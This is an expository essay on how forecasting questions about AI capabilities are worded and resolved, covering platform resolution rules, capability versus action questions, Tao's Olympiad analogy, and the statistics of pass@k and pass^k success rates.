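# Resolution criteria for forecasting questions about what AI systems can do

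## How a forecasting question about AI is written and settled

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a deadline and a written rule for deciding the answer. A typical example, from the forecasting site Metaculus, is "Will Brent crude oil top $140 a barrel before May 2022?" Forecasters answer with a probability, which they can revise as news comes in. Other questions call for a number or a date. Once the outcome is clear, someone declares it, the question "resolves", and the forecasters receive their scores or winnings.

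The written rule is the question's resolution criteria. The resolver is whoever applies the rule and declares the outcome, and the resolution source is the publication, leaderboard or organisation that the resolver must follow under the criteria. The oil question is easy to write and settle because exchanges publish the price. No exchange publishes a figure for whether machines can translate, do research or replace an accountant, so whoever writes a question about AI must also define the measure in words, often years before anyone knows what the systems will look like.

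### Who writes the question and who settles it

Metaculus collects probabilities rather than bets, combines them into a community forecast (a median that gives recent forecasts more weight) and scores each forecaster afterwards. Its staff write many of the questions, and any logged-in user can propose one, which moderators then review and edit. Only the site's administrators can resolve a question, and they follow its text, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract. When neither yes nor no fits, they choose "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, or "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the criteria don't fit them. Neither counts towards anyone's score. For a few especially important questions, Metaculus appoints a resolution council of one or more named people to decide instead of the administrators.

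Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets. People buy shares that pay out if the answer is yes, and the current price serves as the probability.

Manifold uses play money and lets anyone open a market and resolve it using their own judgment. Moderators rarely step in. Manifold's rules let them correct a ruling that everyone agrees is wrong, but not one that the market's creator can defend, "even if poorly". Traders are therefore betting partly on how the creator will rule, and some creators publish house rules to make their decisions more predictable. In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he follows the technically correct reading when the criteria are specific and the result does not blatantly violate the question's spirit. He will also close a market before the outcome is known if the price is above 95% or below 5%, he agrees with it, and he thinks it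 has not moved further mostly because traders would have to tie up their play money.

Polymarket uses cryptocurrency and a more elaborate procedure. Each market has a title and a set of rules, and the rules take precedence. When something seems to have happened, anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750, and anyone else has two hours to dispute it with a bond of their own. An undisputed proposal stands. A first dispute starts a new round, and a second sends the matter to a vote among holders of a separate cryptocurrency called UMA. A disputed market takes four to six days to settle. Scott Alexander (2026) explains in *Mantic Monday* that voters stay more or less honest because those on the losing side forfeit their stake to the winners. Everyone therefore tries to vote as they expect the others to, and the truth is usually the easiest answer to converge on.

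Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, decides the outcomes of its own markets. Under the procedure in its *Market Outcomes*, each contract names a source, and Kalshi determines the outcome from the contract's rules and what the source reports. The contract wording can be very literal. One contract defines the result as whatever value the source agency has documented at a fixed hour on the expiration date, though Kalshi may open a review at its sole discretion, and its *Rulebook* (2024) provides for an Outcome Review Committee. Alexander describes a Kalshi market on the television audience for the 2025 Oscars. The *New York Times* published a viewing figure minutes after the ceremony and a higher, correct one the next day. Kalshi settled on the first figure because the criteria required only that a major news source had published it.

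In a private bet, the two parties write the terms without a platform, try to agree on the facts, and look for a judge if they can't. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100. As the date approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and even "restaurant" covered, and they needed an arbiter.

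### Three decisions hidden in one question

The question "Will AI be able to translate a novel by 2030?" could fairly be resolved either way because it does not specify how good the translation must be. A chatbot can already put every sentence of a novel into another language, so a lenient resolver could answer yes today. A strict resolver could require a translation that bilingual critics rank level with the best human work, and might answer no at the deadline.

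The phrase "be able to" makes a forecasting question ambiguous. Suppose a model would produce a fine Korean translation of *Middlemarch* if asked, but nobody has asked. The answer is yes if this is a capability question, which is about whether a system can do something, whether or not anyone has had it do so. It is no if this is an action question, which is about whether a system has done it, usually with a public record.

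The phrase "a novel" is also unclear, because it doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. A team might run fifty novels through a model, throw away forty-nine bad translations and publish the fiftieth. AI would then have translated a novel, with a success rate (the share of attempts, under stated conditions, that succeed) of 2%. Whether that should count depends on whether the task is a feat or a skill. Proving an open theorem is a feat, because even one success in fifty would be a triumph. Mathematicians can check the proof by itself and ignore the failures. A skill matters only if the system does it dependably on new cases. Translation is a skill for a publisher who wants to hand manuscripts to a machine, because the machine has to work on the next book too.

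Someone also has to judge the result. Three bilingual readers, a prize jury and the developer writing on its own blog could give three different verdicts on the same text. The judge also needs to know what is being tested. It might be a model alone, or a model with a glossary, a large computing budget and a human editor who rewrites the dialogue. The system under test is the model together with the tools, prompts, budget and human help it may use, and the question's eight words don't specify it.

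The writer of a forecasting question about AI has to decide whether the system must have done a task or only be able to do it, how often it must succeed, and who will settle the question and on what evidence. These decisions constrain one another. An action tends to leave a record that a resolver can look up in minutes, but if nobody has used an ability, somebody has to run a test or make a judgment. If the question requires a success rate, the resolver also needs a count of the failures, which an announcement of a single success, such as one published translation, may leave out.

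### How wording fails

The *AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019) is a free set of standard definitions for AI terms, intended to save question writers from solving the same problems of definition each time. Writers use it by adding a version tag to a question, so that later improvements to an entry do not change what earlier forecasters were answering. Two forecasting researchers, Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, produced it through their company, Parallel, with users of Metaculus' AI forecasting platform and funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

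A single word in a forecasting question can need a detailed definition. Parallel's *Dictionary v0.3.0* counts a job as "automatable" once a machine can do it better than an employee of median skill, "with 6 months of training or less", for no more than 10,000 times what that employee costs. This is a standard of ability, so a job can meet it even if the price is so high that no employer has replaced anyone. The definition is also unclear about whether the six-month training limit applies to the machine or the employee.

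Parallel's *Best practices for question writing* lists ways a question can miss the uncertainty its writer cared about. A question can be ambiguous, because terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "hardcoded knowledge" mean different things to different people. It can also be underspecified, which is harder to spot because every word may be clear. In Parallel's example, a question resolves yes if an article in a reputable journal finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer transcription errors than people do. The criteria don't cover an article that finds the software better than people in a few domains but worse in most.

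A spurious resolution satisfies a question's wording but not its purpose. Parallel adapts one example from a real question in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, about whether an incident would cause loss of life in the South China Sea by 2018. The question was meant to capture a clash between states over politically contested waters, but it would also have resolved yes if a battleship had accidentally run over a fishing boat and killed someone. Another question was whether an AI lab would be nationalised by 2024. It could have resolved yes if the American government had taken over Ford for reasons related to car-making, because Ford had a division that researched self-driving cars. For the novel, the equivalent might be a publicity stunt in which a machine wrote one draft of a very short book and an editor quietly redid most of it.

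A badly chosen threshold can spoil an otherwise sound question. The date at which machines could do 100% of jobs may be much later than the date for 99.999%, because some odd occupation, such as Parallel's example of underwater basket weaving, may resist automation for unimportant reasons. Parallel also mentions the question of whether global investment in AI research would stay below $100 trillion in 2020. Everyone knew it would, so the forecasts carried no information. Thresholds between about $30 billion and $100 billion might have been worth asking about. Parallel also lists the problem of trivial pathways, where something unrelated to the difficulty of the task decides the outcome.

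In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks writers to define their terms, work through edge cases, and say what happens if the named source stops publishing. A question should also pass a test that Metaculus credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively if the criteria came true. One of its examples of a question that fails is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" A clairvoyant could watch every AI system of the 2040s and still not know how to tell such a goal from one that humans supplied. Metaculus recommends replacing a question like this with several narrower ones that someone can check.

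Metaculus rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless it judges them important enough to deserve the effort. A question that required the administrator to commission and assess fifty translated novels would far exceed that limit. The rule therefore favours questions that can be settled with results somebody else has already published, and these tend to be about what AI systems have done.

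When a question relies on a published source, it can be unclear whether the forecast is about what the source reports or what is true. Metaculus assumes the truth unless the question writer stresses otherwise. Polymarket made the opposite choice, with bad results, in a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The rules named the maps of the Institute for the Study of War, a research group. According to Alexander, the map falsely showed the town under Russian control a few hours before the resolution. Polymarket resolved the market as yes, the advance disappeared from the map, and the institute said the edit was unapproved.

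Adding rules does not remove every ambiguity. Metaculus wants a question's headline to match its criteria exactly, and every added clause makes that harder. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the more a writer specifies, the more likely a serious mismatch becomes between the question people want answered and the decision tree that settles it. *Systematizing Epistemics*, another LessWrong post, recommends that resolvers use the question's intent as a guide when ambiguity remains. That seems right, but it works only if the writer recorded that intent.

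### What a fault does to the forecast

Bad criteria do harm long before anybody has to apply them. A forecaster earns points or money for predicting the declared outcome, and the technology affects that outcome only by way of the criteria and the resolver. Let *t* be the probability that the thing the question is really about happens, *h* the probability that the resolver declares yes if it does, and *f* the probability of a yes if it does not. The forecast that pays best is then

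P(yes) = *t* × *h* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

Let *t* be the probability that the technology arrives, *h* the probability that the question resolves yes if it does, and *f* the probability that the question resolves yes if it doesn't. With perfect criteria, *h* is 1, *f* is 0, and the forecast equals *t*. If loose wording makes *h* 0.6 and *f* 0.4, someone who gives the technology a 10% chance should forecast 42%, and someone who gives it a 90% chance should forecast 58%. Their forecasts differ by only 16 percentage points, although their estimates of *t* differ by 80. A reader can't recover *t* from a forecast without knowing *h* and *f*, and forecasters will make different guesses about those.

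Forecasters may not notice that they interpret a question differently. Metaculus describes two people who both read the criteria diligently and reach different, equally reasonable interpretations. On the novel question, two forecasters with identical views of the technology could enter 95% and 5%. One of them will get a poor score through no fault of their own, and until the question resolves, the community forecast will reflect how many people took each reading.

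In real markets, the price can come to depend mainly on how traders expect the resolver to rule. Polymarket traders bet over $100 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, who had vowed not to wear a suit until the war ended, would wear one. He appeared in jackets that might or might not have counted as suits. Everyone could see the photographs, so according to Alexander, traders had to predict whether the UMA voters who resolved the question would follow their own earlier ruling or the newspapers, which had begun to call his outfit a suit. The voters switched sides several times before settling on no.

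The option of annulling a bad question distorts the forecasts on it. An annulled question doesn't affect a forecaster's score, so the best strategy is to forecast as if the question won't be annulled. Metaculus warns against questions with no clear mechanism for resolving no, where the realistic outcomes are yes and annulment. The forecast with the best expected score on such a question is close to 100%, however improbable the event. The opposite happens with "Will the world end in 2024?", where the best forecast is the lowest the platform allows, because no one would be left to score if the world ended.

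Fixing a question while it is open can also cause problems, because a clarification that changes the meaning penalises people who read the old text correctly. Metaculus prefers to clarify early, before many forecasts have come in, and in many cases declares the question ambiguous or annuls it instead. Polymarket may add context to a market's rules if this does not change the question's fundamental intent. In 2025 it tried this very late, in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. Holders of yes shares had pressed for a favourable vote while the staff were away, and by Alexander's account an employee arrived with two minutes left to say that the answer should be no. That was too little time to change the voters' minds, so Polymarket changed its own opinion to yes, and the vote closed at 99% yes.

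## Being able to do something and having done it

The writer of a capability question needs to decide what "can" means when the system may never have done the task.

### What "can" means for a machine

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed such an account in 2024, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts it. On this account, a machine learning system has the capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". "Tried" is in quotation marks because the account doesn't assume that models have intentions. A model counts as trying to do X if aiming at X explains its output better than any alternative, such as random guessing or copying.

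Under the full definition, a system can do X if there is some set of background conditions, such as the prompt and the software around the model, under which it succeeds dependably, over a range of cases, whenever it tries. A forecasting question needs a narrower definition, because a resolver can't search every possible set-up. In a forecasting question, a system can do X if it would succeed dependably when given the task under the conditions that the question states.

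The word "reliably" rules out luck. A program that picks every word at random has a tiny chance of producing a correct proof, but nobody would say it can do mathematics. The "if it tried" clause allows for failures that reveal little about ability. A model may fail because the prompt was poor, or refuse because its developer trained it to, and then succeed when the prompt changes.

The requirement that the model be trying to do X rules out coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model has not added anything. A tester can show this by changing 23 to 24, because the model will still answer 57 when adding would give 58. Rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should make no difference to a model that adds. The same approach can expose a model that has memorised the answers to a test, because it will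 do worse on new questions. The approach is harder to apply to translation, where almost any change to the input should change the output.

An old objection to definitions of this kind is that someone can meet them and still lack the ability. In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer gave the example of a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. If he tried to take one from a bowl he would succeed, but the aversion stops him from trying, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one. The AI equivalent is a model that might well succeed at a task if it tried, but whose training makes it refuse so thoroughly that no prompt can get it to try.

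Harding and Sharadin accept that this is a problem and point to a possible fix, which is to require that some action leading to X be practically open to the model, meaning the model has a reasonable probability of producing it. Forecasters probably don't need to settle the matter. A question writer can avoid it by saying whether the question covers the publicly released model or a version without the refusals, and whether testers may train it further. It also helps to say whose ability is in question, because an inexperienced programmer might be able to write malware with a model's help even if the model could not do it alone.

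### Tao's Olympiad analogy

The conditions in "under stated conditions" can vary widely. In July 2025, around the time that AI companies announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote on the social network Mastodon that the capability of current tools varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help a tool gets and on how people report the results. He warned against treating capability as "a singular quantity", with any given task either within reach of current tools or not.

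Tao illustrated this with the contest itself. Each country sends six students and a team leader. On each of two days the students have four and a half hours for three problems, working alone with pen and paper. He then imagined changing the format:

- The students get several days for each problem, or the leader puts them in an expensive machine in which months or years pass for them during the exam.
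- The leader rewrites the problems beforehand in a form the students find easier.
- The students may use calculators, algebra software, programs that check formal proofs, textbooks and the internet.
- All six work on the same problem together and tell each other about partial progress and dead ends.
- The leader suggests promising approaches and steps in when a student spends too long on a bad one.
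- All six hand their solutions to the leader, who enters only the best one for each problem.
- If nobody has a satisfactory solution, the leader withdraws the team without anyone hearing that it took part.

The students still write every solution under these altered rules. But Tao said a team that might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of them. He said he would not comment on companies' self-reported AI results if the companies hadn't disclosed their method in advance.

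Every item on the list has a counterpart in AI testing, such as the computing budget or the human who steers the model. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* notes that models often generate several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest, which would probably raise the students' scores too. Silent withdrawal is the most troublesome item for forecasters because it leaves no public record, so they can count the announced successes but not the teams that withdrew.

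Most teenagers would still score close to zero with nearly all of this help, so a machine that solves the problems under generous rules has done something remarkable. The details of the rules may not matter much for a question about whether machines can solve such problems at all, but they matter a great deal when a question involves a threshold or a comparison between machines and people, because changing the format can then change the answer.

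Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, make a related argument about benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions on which developers compare models. They say that a benchmark score is evidence from which people infer a capability, and that the inference depends on a theory of what being capable means. Most AI evaluations rely on the simplest theory without saying so. It treats the score on question *i* as an underlying ability plus random error:

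score*ᵢ* = ability*ᵢ* + error*ᵢ*

An evaluator who averages over enough questions should then get close to the true ability. Jo and Wilson argue that a more realistic model for AI has further terms:

score*ᵢ* = ability*ᵢ* + *s*(phrasing) + *r*(settings) + *g*(context) + error*ᵢ*

The settings include how much randomness the model uses in choosing words, and the context includes any standing instructions. Both shift the score in a consistent direction, so repeating the test with the same settings and context won't average out their effects.

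The choice of theory can also change how models rank. Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive school tests, estimates ability partly from how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Two models with the same percentage of correct answers can therefore get different ability estimates. A forecasting question that asks whether a model "scores 90% on this benchmark" uses the plain average to measure ability, even if the writer didn't choose that measure deliberately.

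### From an ability to a record

Even if a model can do the task by the deadline, an action question won't resolve yes unless several other things happen. Somebody has to care enough to spend time and money on an attempt. The model's developer has to give that person access and not block the request, or make the attempt itself. The attempt has to succeed, which may take a good prompt and some patience. Finally, somebody has to publish the result, and others have to check it before the deadline.

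Say that a forecaster gives the ability an 80% chance. If the ability exists, the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will try properly, meaning with permission and well enough to succeed. If that happens, there is a 70% chance that the result will be public and checked in time. The forecast should be

P(yes) = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28

The forecaster gives the ability an 80% chance, but a reader who sees 28% may conclude that the forecaster doubts the technology. In the earlier formula, *t* is 0.8, *h* is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and *f* is zero if the question can't resolve yes through luck or hype.

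The forecast also responds oddly to news. The table changes one or more of the numbers and leaves the others alone.

| Situation | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 28% |
| The ability becomes certain | 1 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 35% |
| A developer opens access, so a proper attempt becomes likely | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 | 50% |
| A forecaster doubts the ability but expects a rush to try it | 0.35 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 28% |

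Complete proof that the ability exists would raise the forecast by only seven percentage points, while a change in one company's access policy would raise it by 22. The forecaster in the last row thinks the technology will probably fail, yet gives the same 28% as the one in the first row.

In extreme cases the ability hardly affects the forecast. Parallel's list of faults includes these cases as "trivial pathways". One of its examples is "When will there be a superhuman Angry Birds agent using no hardcoded knowledge?" Angry Birds is a video game in which the player catapults birds at structures to knock them down, so a program that plays it has to anticipate the physics. A forecaster who looked into the question would have found a yearly competition that attracted little interest and in which performance had even declined. The date therefore depended on whether anyone with enough money and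 competence would decide to work on the game, and knowledge of the technical problem was of little use.

Another example concerns Dota 2, a team strategy game that OpenAI had trained a system to play. The question was how sample efficient the best agent would be in 2020, meaning how little practice it would need to play at a given level. The answer depended mainly on whether OpenAI would build another agent. Parallel's third example is whether the computing power used for the largest AI training run would fail to grow 32-fold in some two-year interval before 2024. A forecaster could answer this largely by looking at how often anyone carries out very large runs, even though the question seems to be about hardware and money.

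The forecasters in these examples are right to rely on other people's plans, because those plans are the best guide to the outcome. But readers make a mistake when they treat the forecasts as estimates of technical progress.

### A market that needed an experiment

Manifold's *Will AI convincingly mimic Scott Alexander's writing in style, depth, and insight* shows how much work can be needed to resolve a question yes even if an AI already has the ability. The market required an AI to write a post of more than 3,000 words on the kind of topic Alexander usually blogs about, such as psychiatry, probability or AI, in his style and with comparable insight. The AI also had to pass a test with at least 30 readers who knew his work. The market was to resolve no unless someone published the post, the procedure and the results before 2026.

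Under the criteria, the AI had to pass any one of three tests. In the first, readers would see the AI's post with up to four genuine ones and rate the likelihood that Alexander wrote each. The AI's post needed an average rating of 75 out of 100. In the second, at least 60% of readers had to fail to pick out the AI's post. In the third, readers would see pairs of posts, one genuine and one not, and at least 60% of readers had to misjudge at least 30% of the pairs.

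These thresholds are inconsistent. If the imitation is perfect, readers can only rate each post by the odds that it is Alexander's. With four genuine posts and one imitation, those odds are 80% for every post, so the AI scores 80 and passes the first test. With one genuine post and one imitation, the same perfect imitation scores 50 and fails. The third test is much easier, since the AI would pass even if every reader chose correctly in 70% of the pairs.

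The larger obstacle was getting anyone to run a test. Readers who know Alexander's blog have usually read his published posts, so they could spot an imitation because it was new to them. To avoid this, the market's creator suggested that Alexander set aside unpublished drafts, or that a hundred readers stay off the blog for a month before taking part. The creator also kept discretion over whether a test was fair.

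In July 2025 the market stood at 10%. That price would be right if an AI had an 80% chance of passing a suitable test and there were a one-in-eight chance that somebody would run and publish one. It would also be right if a test were certain and the AI had a 10% chance of passing, so readers can't distinguish the two cases from the price alone.

Writers sometimes run such experiments. In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, Hanania reports asking his readers to tell his writing from an AI's, and most had trouble. He also recalls a blind test that Alexander ran in 2024, in which people told human art from AI art 60.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But each test took place because a writer with a large audience felt like running it, and forecasters interested in AI prose should not have to predict that.

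### Asking about the ability directly

The Alexander market could have asked whether an AI would be *able* to write such a post, without requiring anyone to test it. That is presumably closer to what most traders wanted to know, and they would not have had to predict whether the organiser would be keen enough to run the test. But the resolver would have had to judge the outcome of a test that nobody had run. He could read a few imitations himself, or reason from how well models imitate other writers, and another honest resolver might disagree with him. Almost anyone can check the answer to an action question, but that answer depends on interest and permission as well as ability.

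One solution is to arrange the test when writing the question. If someone commits to running it near the deadline, an attempt becomes almost certain, and the forecast is mostly about what the system can do. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* committed to running an experiment with human judges. In November 2025, he also promised to stop trading on the market before the experiment began, so that nobody would read his bets as inside information.

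Promising to run a test creates other problems. One commenter on the philosophy market pointed out that the creator could favour the AI, even without meaning to, by choosing dull human-written encyclopedia entries for comparison. The commenter suggested letting each judge choose instead. A half-hearted attempt can also miss an ability that a better prompt would have brought out, so the commitment should specify which models the tester will use, the budget and the amount of preparation. The test also needs funding, which is easier to find for thirty readers of a blog post than for fifty translated novels.

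An easier remedy is to make the question conditional on a test. Manifold's *Will an AI generate a blog post indistinguishable from Robin Hanson's writing* includes the words "if tested before 2026". Hanson is an economist who writes the blog *Overcoming Bias*. This market stood at 81% in July 2025, when the Alexander market stood at 10%. The extra words may not explain the whole gap, since Hanson may be easier to imitate and his market had only 25 traders. A Manifold version with a 2030 deadline stood at 76% in March 2025, lower than the 2026 version four months later, even though four more years of progress should make success more likely. With so few traders, neither price deserves much weight.

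A conditional question is usually annulled if nobody runs the test. As with any question that may be annulled, forecasters do best to ignore that possibility. They then forecast how the test will turn out if it happens, which is what the question writer wants to know.

Published tests may not be typical of all the tests people run. Suppose again that a forecaster is 80% confident that the system is able, and that people try properly half the time whether or not it is. If they publish 70% of successes but only 20% of failures, the probability of a published success is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28 and that of a published failure is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02. A published test is then a success with probability 0.28 / 0.30 = 93%, so the forecaster should enter 93%. If people published failures as often as successes, the correct forecast would be 80%. Conditional questions therefore work best when the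 tester registers the test publicly before running it, and the condition refers to registered tests rather than published ones.

A question writer can also ask two questions: whether anyone will publish a qualifying test by the deadline, and whether the system will pass if someone does. If passes and failures are equally likely to be published, the forecaster in the example would answer 35% and 80%. Multiplying these gives the original 28%, but the separate answers show that the doubt is mostly about the testing rather than the technology. However, the second question has a 65% chance of being annulled, so forecasters have less reason to work hard on it. Funding a test is probably worth the expense for an ability that nobody is otherwise likely to test.

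### When the act is what matters

Some people want to forecast what AI systems will do rather than what they can do. A literary translator deciding whether to change careers, for example, needs to know how many novels publishers will have machines translate. That number could be lower if readers dislike machine translations or a union contract forbids them, so a question about adoption should take these factors into account.

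People may not notice when a definition of advanced AI mixes what systems can do with what they have done. Some forecasters use "transformative AI" for AI that precipitates a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Suppose one year's systems would take ten years to cause such a change, and the next year's would take one. The later systems would cause the change first, although the earlier ones were already capable of it. A forecast of when the transformation happens is partly a forecast of how quickly businesses and governments put the systems to use.

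For questions about harm, whether to forecast the ability or the act depends on who will use the forecast. An insurer that covers losses from cyberattacks pays out only when an attack takes place, so it needs the probability of an attack, which depends partly on whether criminals choose to attempt one. A regulator deciding whether a developer may release a model needs to know about the ability beforehand, since a record of the act would come too late to prevent it. It would also be indefensible to have a model help make a dangerous pathogen just to settle a forecast. The regulator therefore has to rely on tests of safer component tasks, and on someone's judgement about how well success on those predicts success on the whole task.

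## How many successes should count: the arithmetic

A test of an ability produces a count, such as seven good translations out of ten. The question writer has to decide beforehand which counts would resolve the question as yes, and that depends on what people would do with the output.

### Which tasks need a success rate

One success is enough to resolve a question about a feat, such as proving a theorem, but a question about a skill, such as translation, needs a success rate and a description of the cases it covers.

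Suppose a model writes 10,000 candidate proofs of an open theorem, and a program that checks formal proofs accepts one. A question about whether an AI has proved the theorem should resolve yes, because the theorem now has a proof. A capability question is harder, because the definition of "can" is meant to exclude luck, and one success in 10,000 looks like luck. For that question, it makes more sense to treat the whole search as one attempt. If each candidate has a 0.03% chance of being correct, a search of 10,000 finds a proof 95% of the time. The model is therefore dependable when combined with a checker and a large budget, though it almost never succeeds alone, and the question can name that combination as the system under test.

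This argument fails if someone could guess the answer. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, 3,000 random guesses have a 95% chance of including it. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) limits its tests to 32 attempts because more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer. The argument also fails if checking takes too long. A mathematician who needed a working day to read each candidate proof would take about 40 years to read 10,000 of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) includes the failed attempts and the work of reviewing them in the cost of a success.

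Programming is a skill, but its output can be easy to check. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) had a model write 100 programs for each of 164 small problems. At least one program passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% when the model had a single try. When the researchers chose one of the 100 programs by the model's confidence, without using the tests, it passed on 44.5% of them. Most of the gain therefore came from having the tests. A programmer who has them can keep trying until a program passes, so a question about such users can reasonably count retries.

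People can also check many pictures at a glance and throw away the bad ones, for example by counting a spider's legs. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want* (2026), Keleher described failing to get that spider, then added an update saying that someone more skilled had managed it after a few attempts.

Retries are less useful when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts every correct output and 5% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 30% of the time, 90% of the accepted outputs are correct, but if it is right 1% of the time, only 17% are. Retries also don't help when a failed attempt does damage, such as by refunding the wrong customer.

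### At least one success, or all of them

Let *p* be the success rate on a task, and suppose the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is called pass@k, and the probability that all of them succeed is called pass^k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 10, pass@k is 97% and pass^k is about 0.0006%, or one in 170,000. This system would satisfy an illustrator who picks the best of ten pictures, but it would be useless to an airline that needed it to handle ten bookings in a row. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every attempt must succeed, because pass@k measures whether a system can find a solution, not whether it does so consistently.

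Three programming problems from Chen and colleagues show how far the measures can diverge. On a single try, their model had a 90% chance of correctly adding one to every number in a list, but by the formulas it would succeed ten times in a row only 35% of the time. It had a 17% chance on a problem about summing certain odd numbers, and would solve it at least once in ten tries 84% of the time. It had a 0.5% chance of reversing a simple code, and would do so at least once in 100 tries 39% of the time.

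Nobody knows *p* exactly, so a tester runs the task *n* times and counts *c* successes. Putting *c*/*n* into the formulas in place of *p* gives a biased result. Suppose *p* is 0.5, so pass@2 is 75%, and a tester estimates pass@2 this way from two runs. A quarter of the time both runs fail and the estimate is 0%. Half the time one succeeds and the estimate is 75%, and a quarter of the time both succeed and it is 100%. The estimates average 62.5%, which is below the true 75%.

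The unbiased estimators look at all the groups of *k* runs that the tester could have picked from the *n*:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, and it is zero when *n* is less than *k*. In the example, the estimate of pass@2 is now 0% if both runs fail and 100% otherwise, so its average is 75%, the correct value.

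Estimates from a few runs can still look extreme. In an example from *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three successes in five runs give a success rate of 60%, a pass@3 of 100% and a pass^3 of 10%. Only two runs failed, so every group of three runs contains at least one success, but just one of the ten groups is all successes. The 100% is an estimate, and another three runs could all fail.

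Both estimators assume that earlier attempts don't affect later ones, so neither applies if an agent changes a database that the next run uses, or if a person improves the prompt after each failure.

### One good answer in ten

A bet about image generators, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, combined two thresholds. The model produces ten images for each of five prompts. It passes if at least three prompts each yield at least one image that is correct in every detail.

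Suppose the model gets any given image right one time in ten. With ten images per prompt, it gets at least one right with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%. The probability of succeeding on exactly three prompts is 10 × 0.65³ × 0.35², where 10 is the number of ways to choose three prompts from five. Adding the probabilities for four and five prompts gives a 77% chance of passing. With only one image per prompt, the model would pass 0.9% of the time.

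| Success rate per image | Passes with ten images per prompt | Passes with one image per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 50% |

The ten-image rule is lenient, but it suits a tool that shows the user ten images and lets them choose, as the bettors said DALL-E 2 did. It would be a bad rule for a system that puts pictures into a newspaper automatically. A forecaster who overlooked the words "at least one of the ten" could be wrong by 76 percentage points even if they knew the model's exact success rate.

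Allowing just a few attempts also raises the success rate. Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, gave ChatGPT three chances at each image. If the chances are independent, a model that succeeds on half of its attempts will succeed at least once in three tries for 88% of the images.

### What a small test can show

Many rules fall between one success and a perfect record. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) covers them with a measure called G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a chosen fraction of *k* attempts succeed. For a rule of nine out of ten, it is

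P(pass) = 10 × *p*⁹ × (1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

The first term is the probability of exactly nine successes and the second is the probability of ten. The table compares this rule with one that requires 90 successes out of 100.

| True success rate | Passes 9 of 10 | Passes 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 74% | 58% |
| 80% | 38% | 0.6% |

A system that fails one time in five still has better than a one-in-three chance of passing the small test, but it almost never passes the larger one. Either rule is a fair way to settle a question if everyone understands that the small test leaves more to luck. Nine successes out of ten show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above about 61%, and ten out of ten show that it is above 74%, so a pass does not establish that the system is 90% reliable.

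If the criteria require evidence of a high success rate, the test needs more attempts. A system with a true rate of exactly 90% gets 29 successes in a row less than 5% of the time, so 29 straight successes show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 90%. Showing a rate above 95% takes 59 straight successes, so 50 perfect translations of 50 novels would not quite be enough. Showing a rate above 99% takes 299.

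A single failure makes the test considerably longer. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), showing with 90% confidence that a system fails less than 5% of the time takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. Even a long perfect record leaves some doubt about the true success rate. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports 604 successes in 604 cases of turning written descriptions into a formal engineering language, which shows a success rate of at least 99.51% with 95% confidence.

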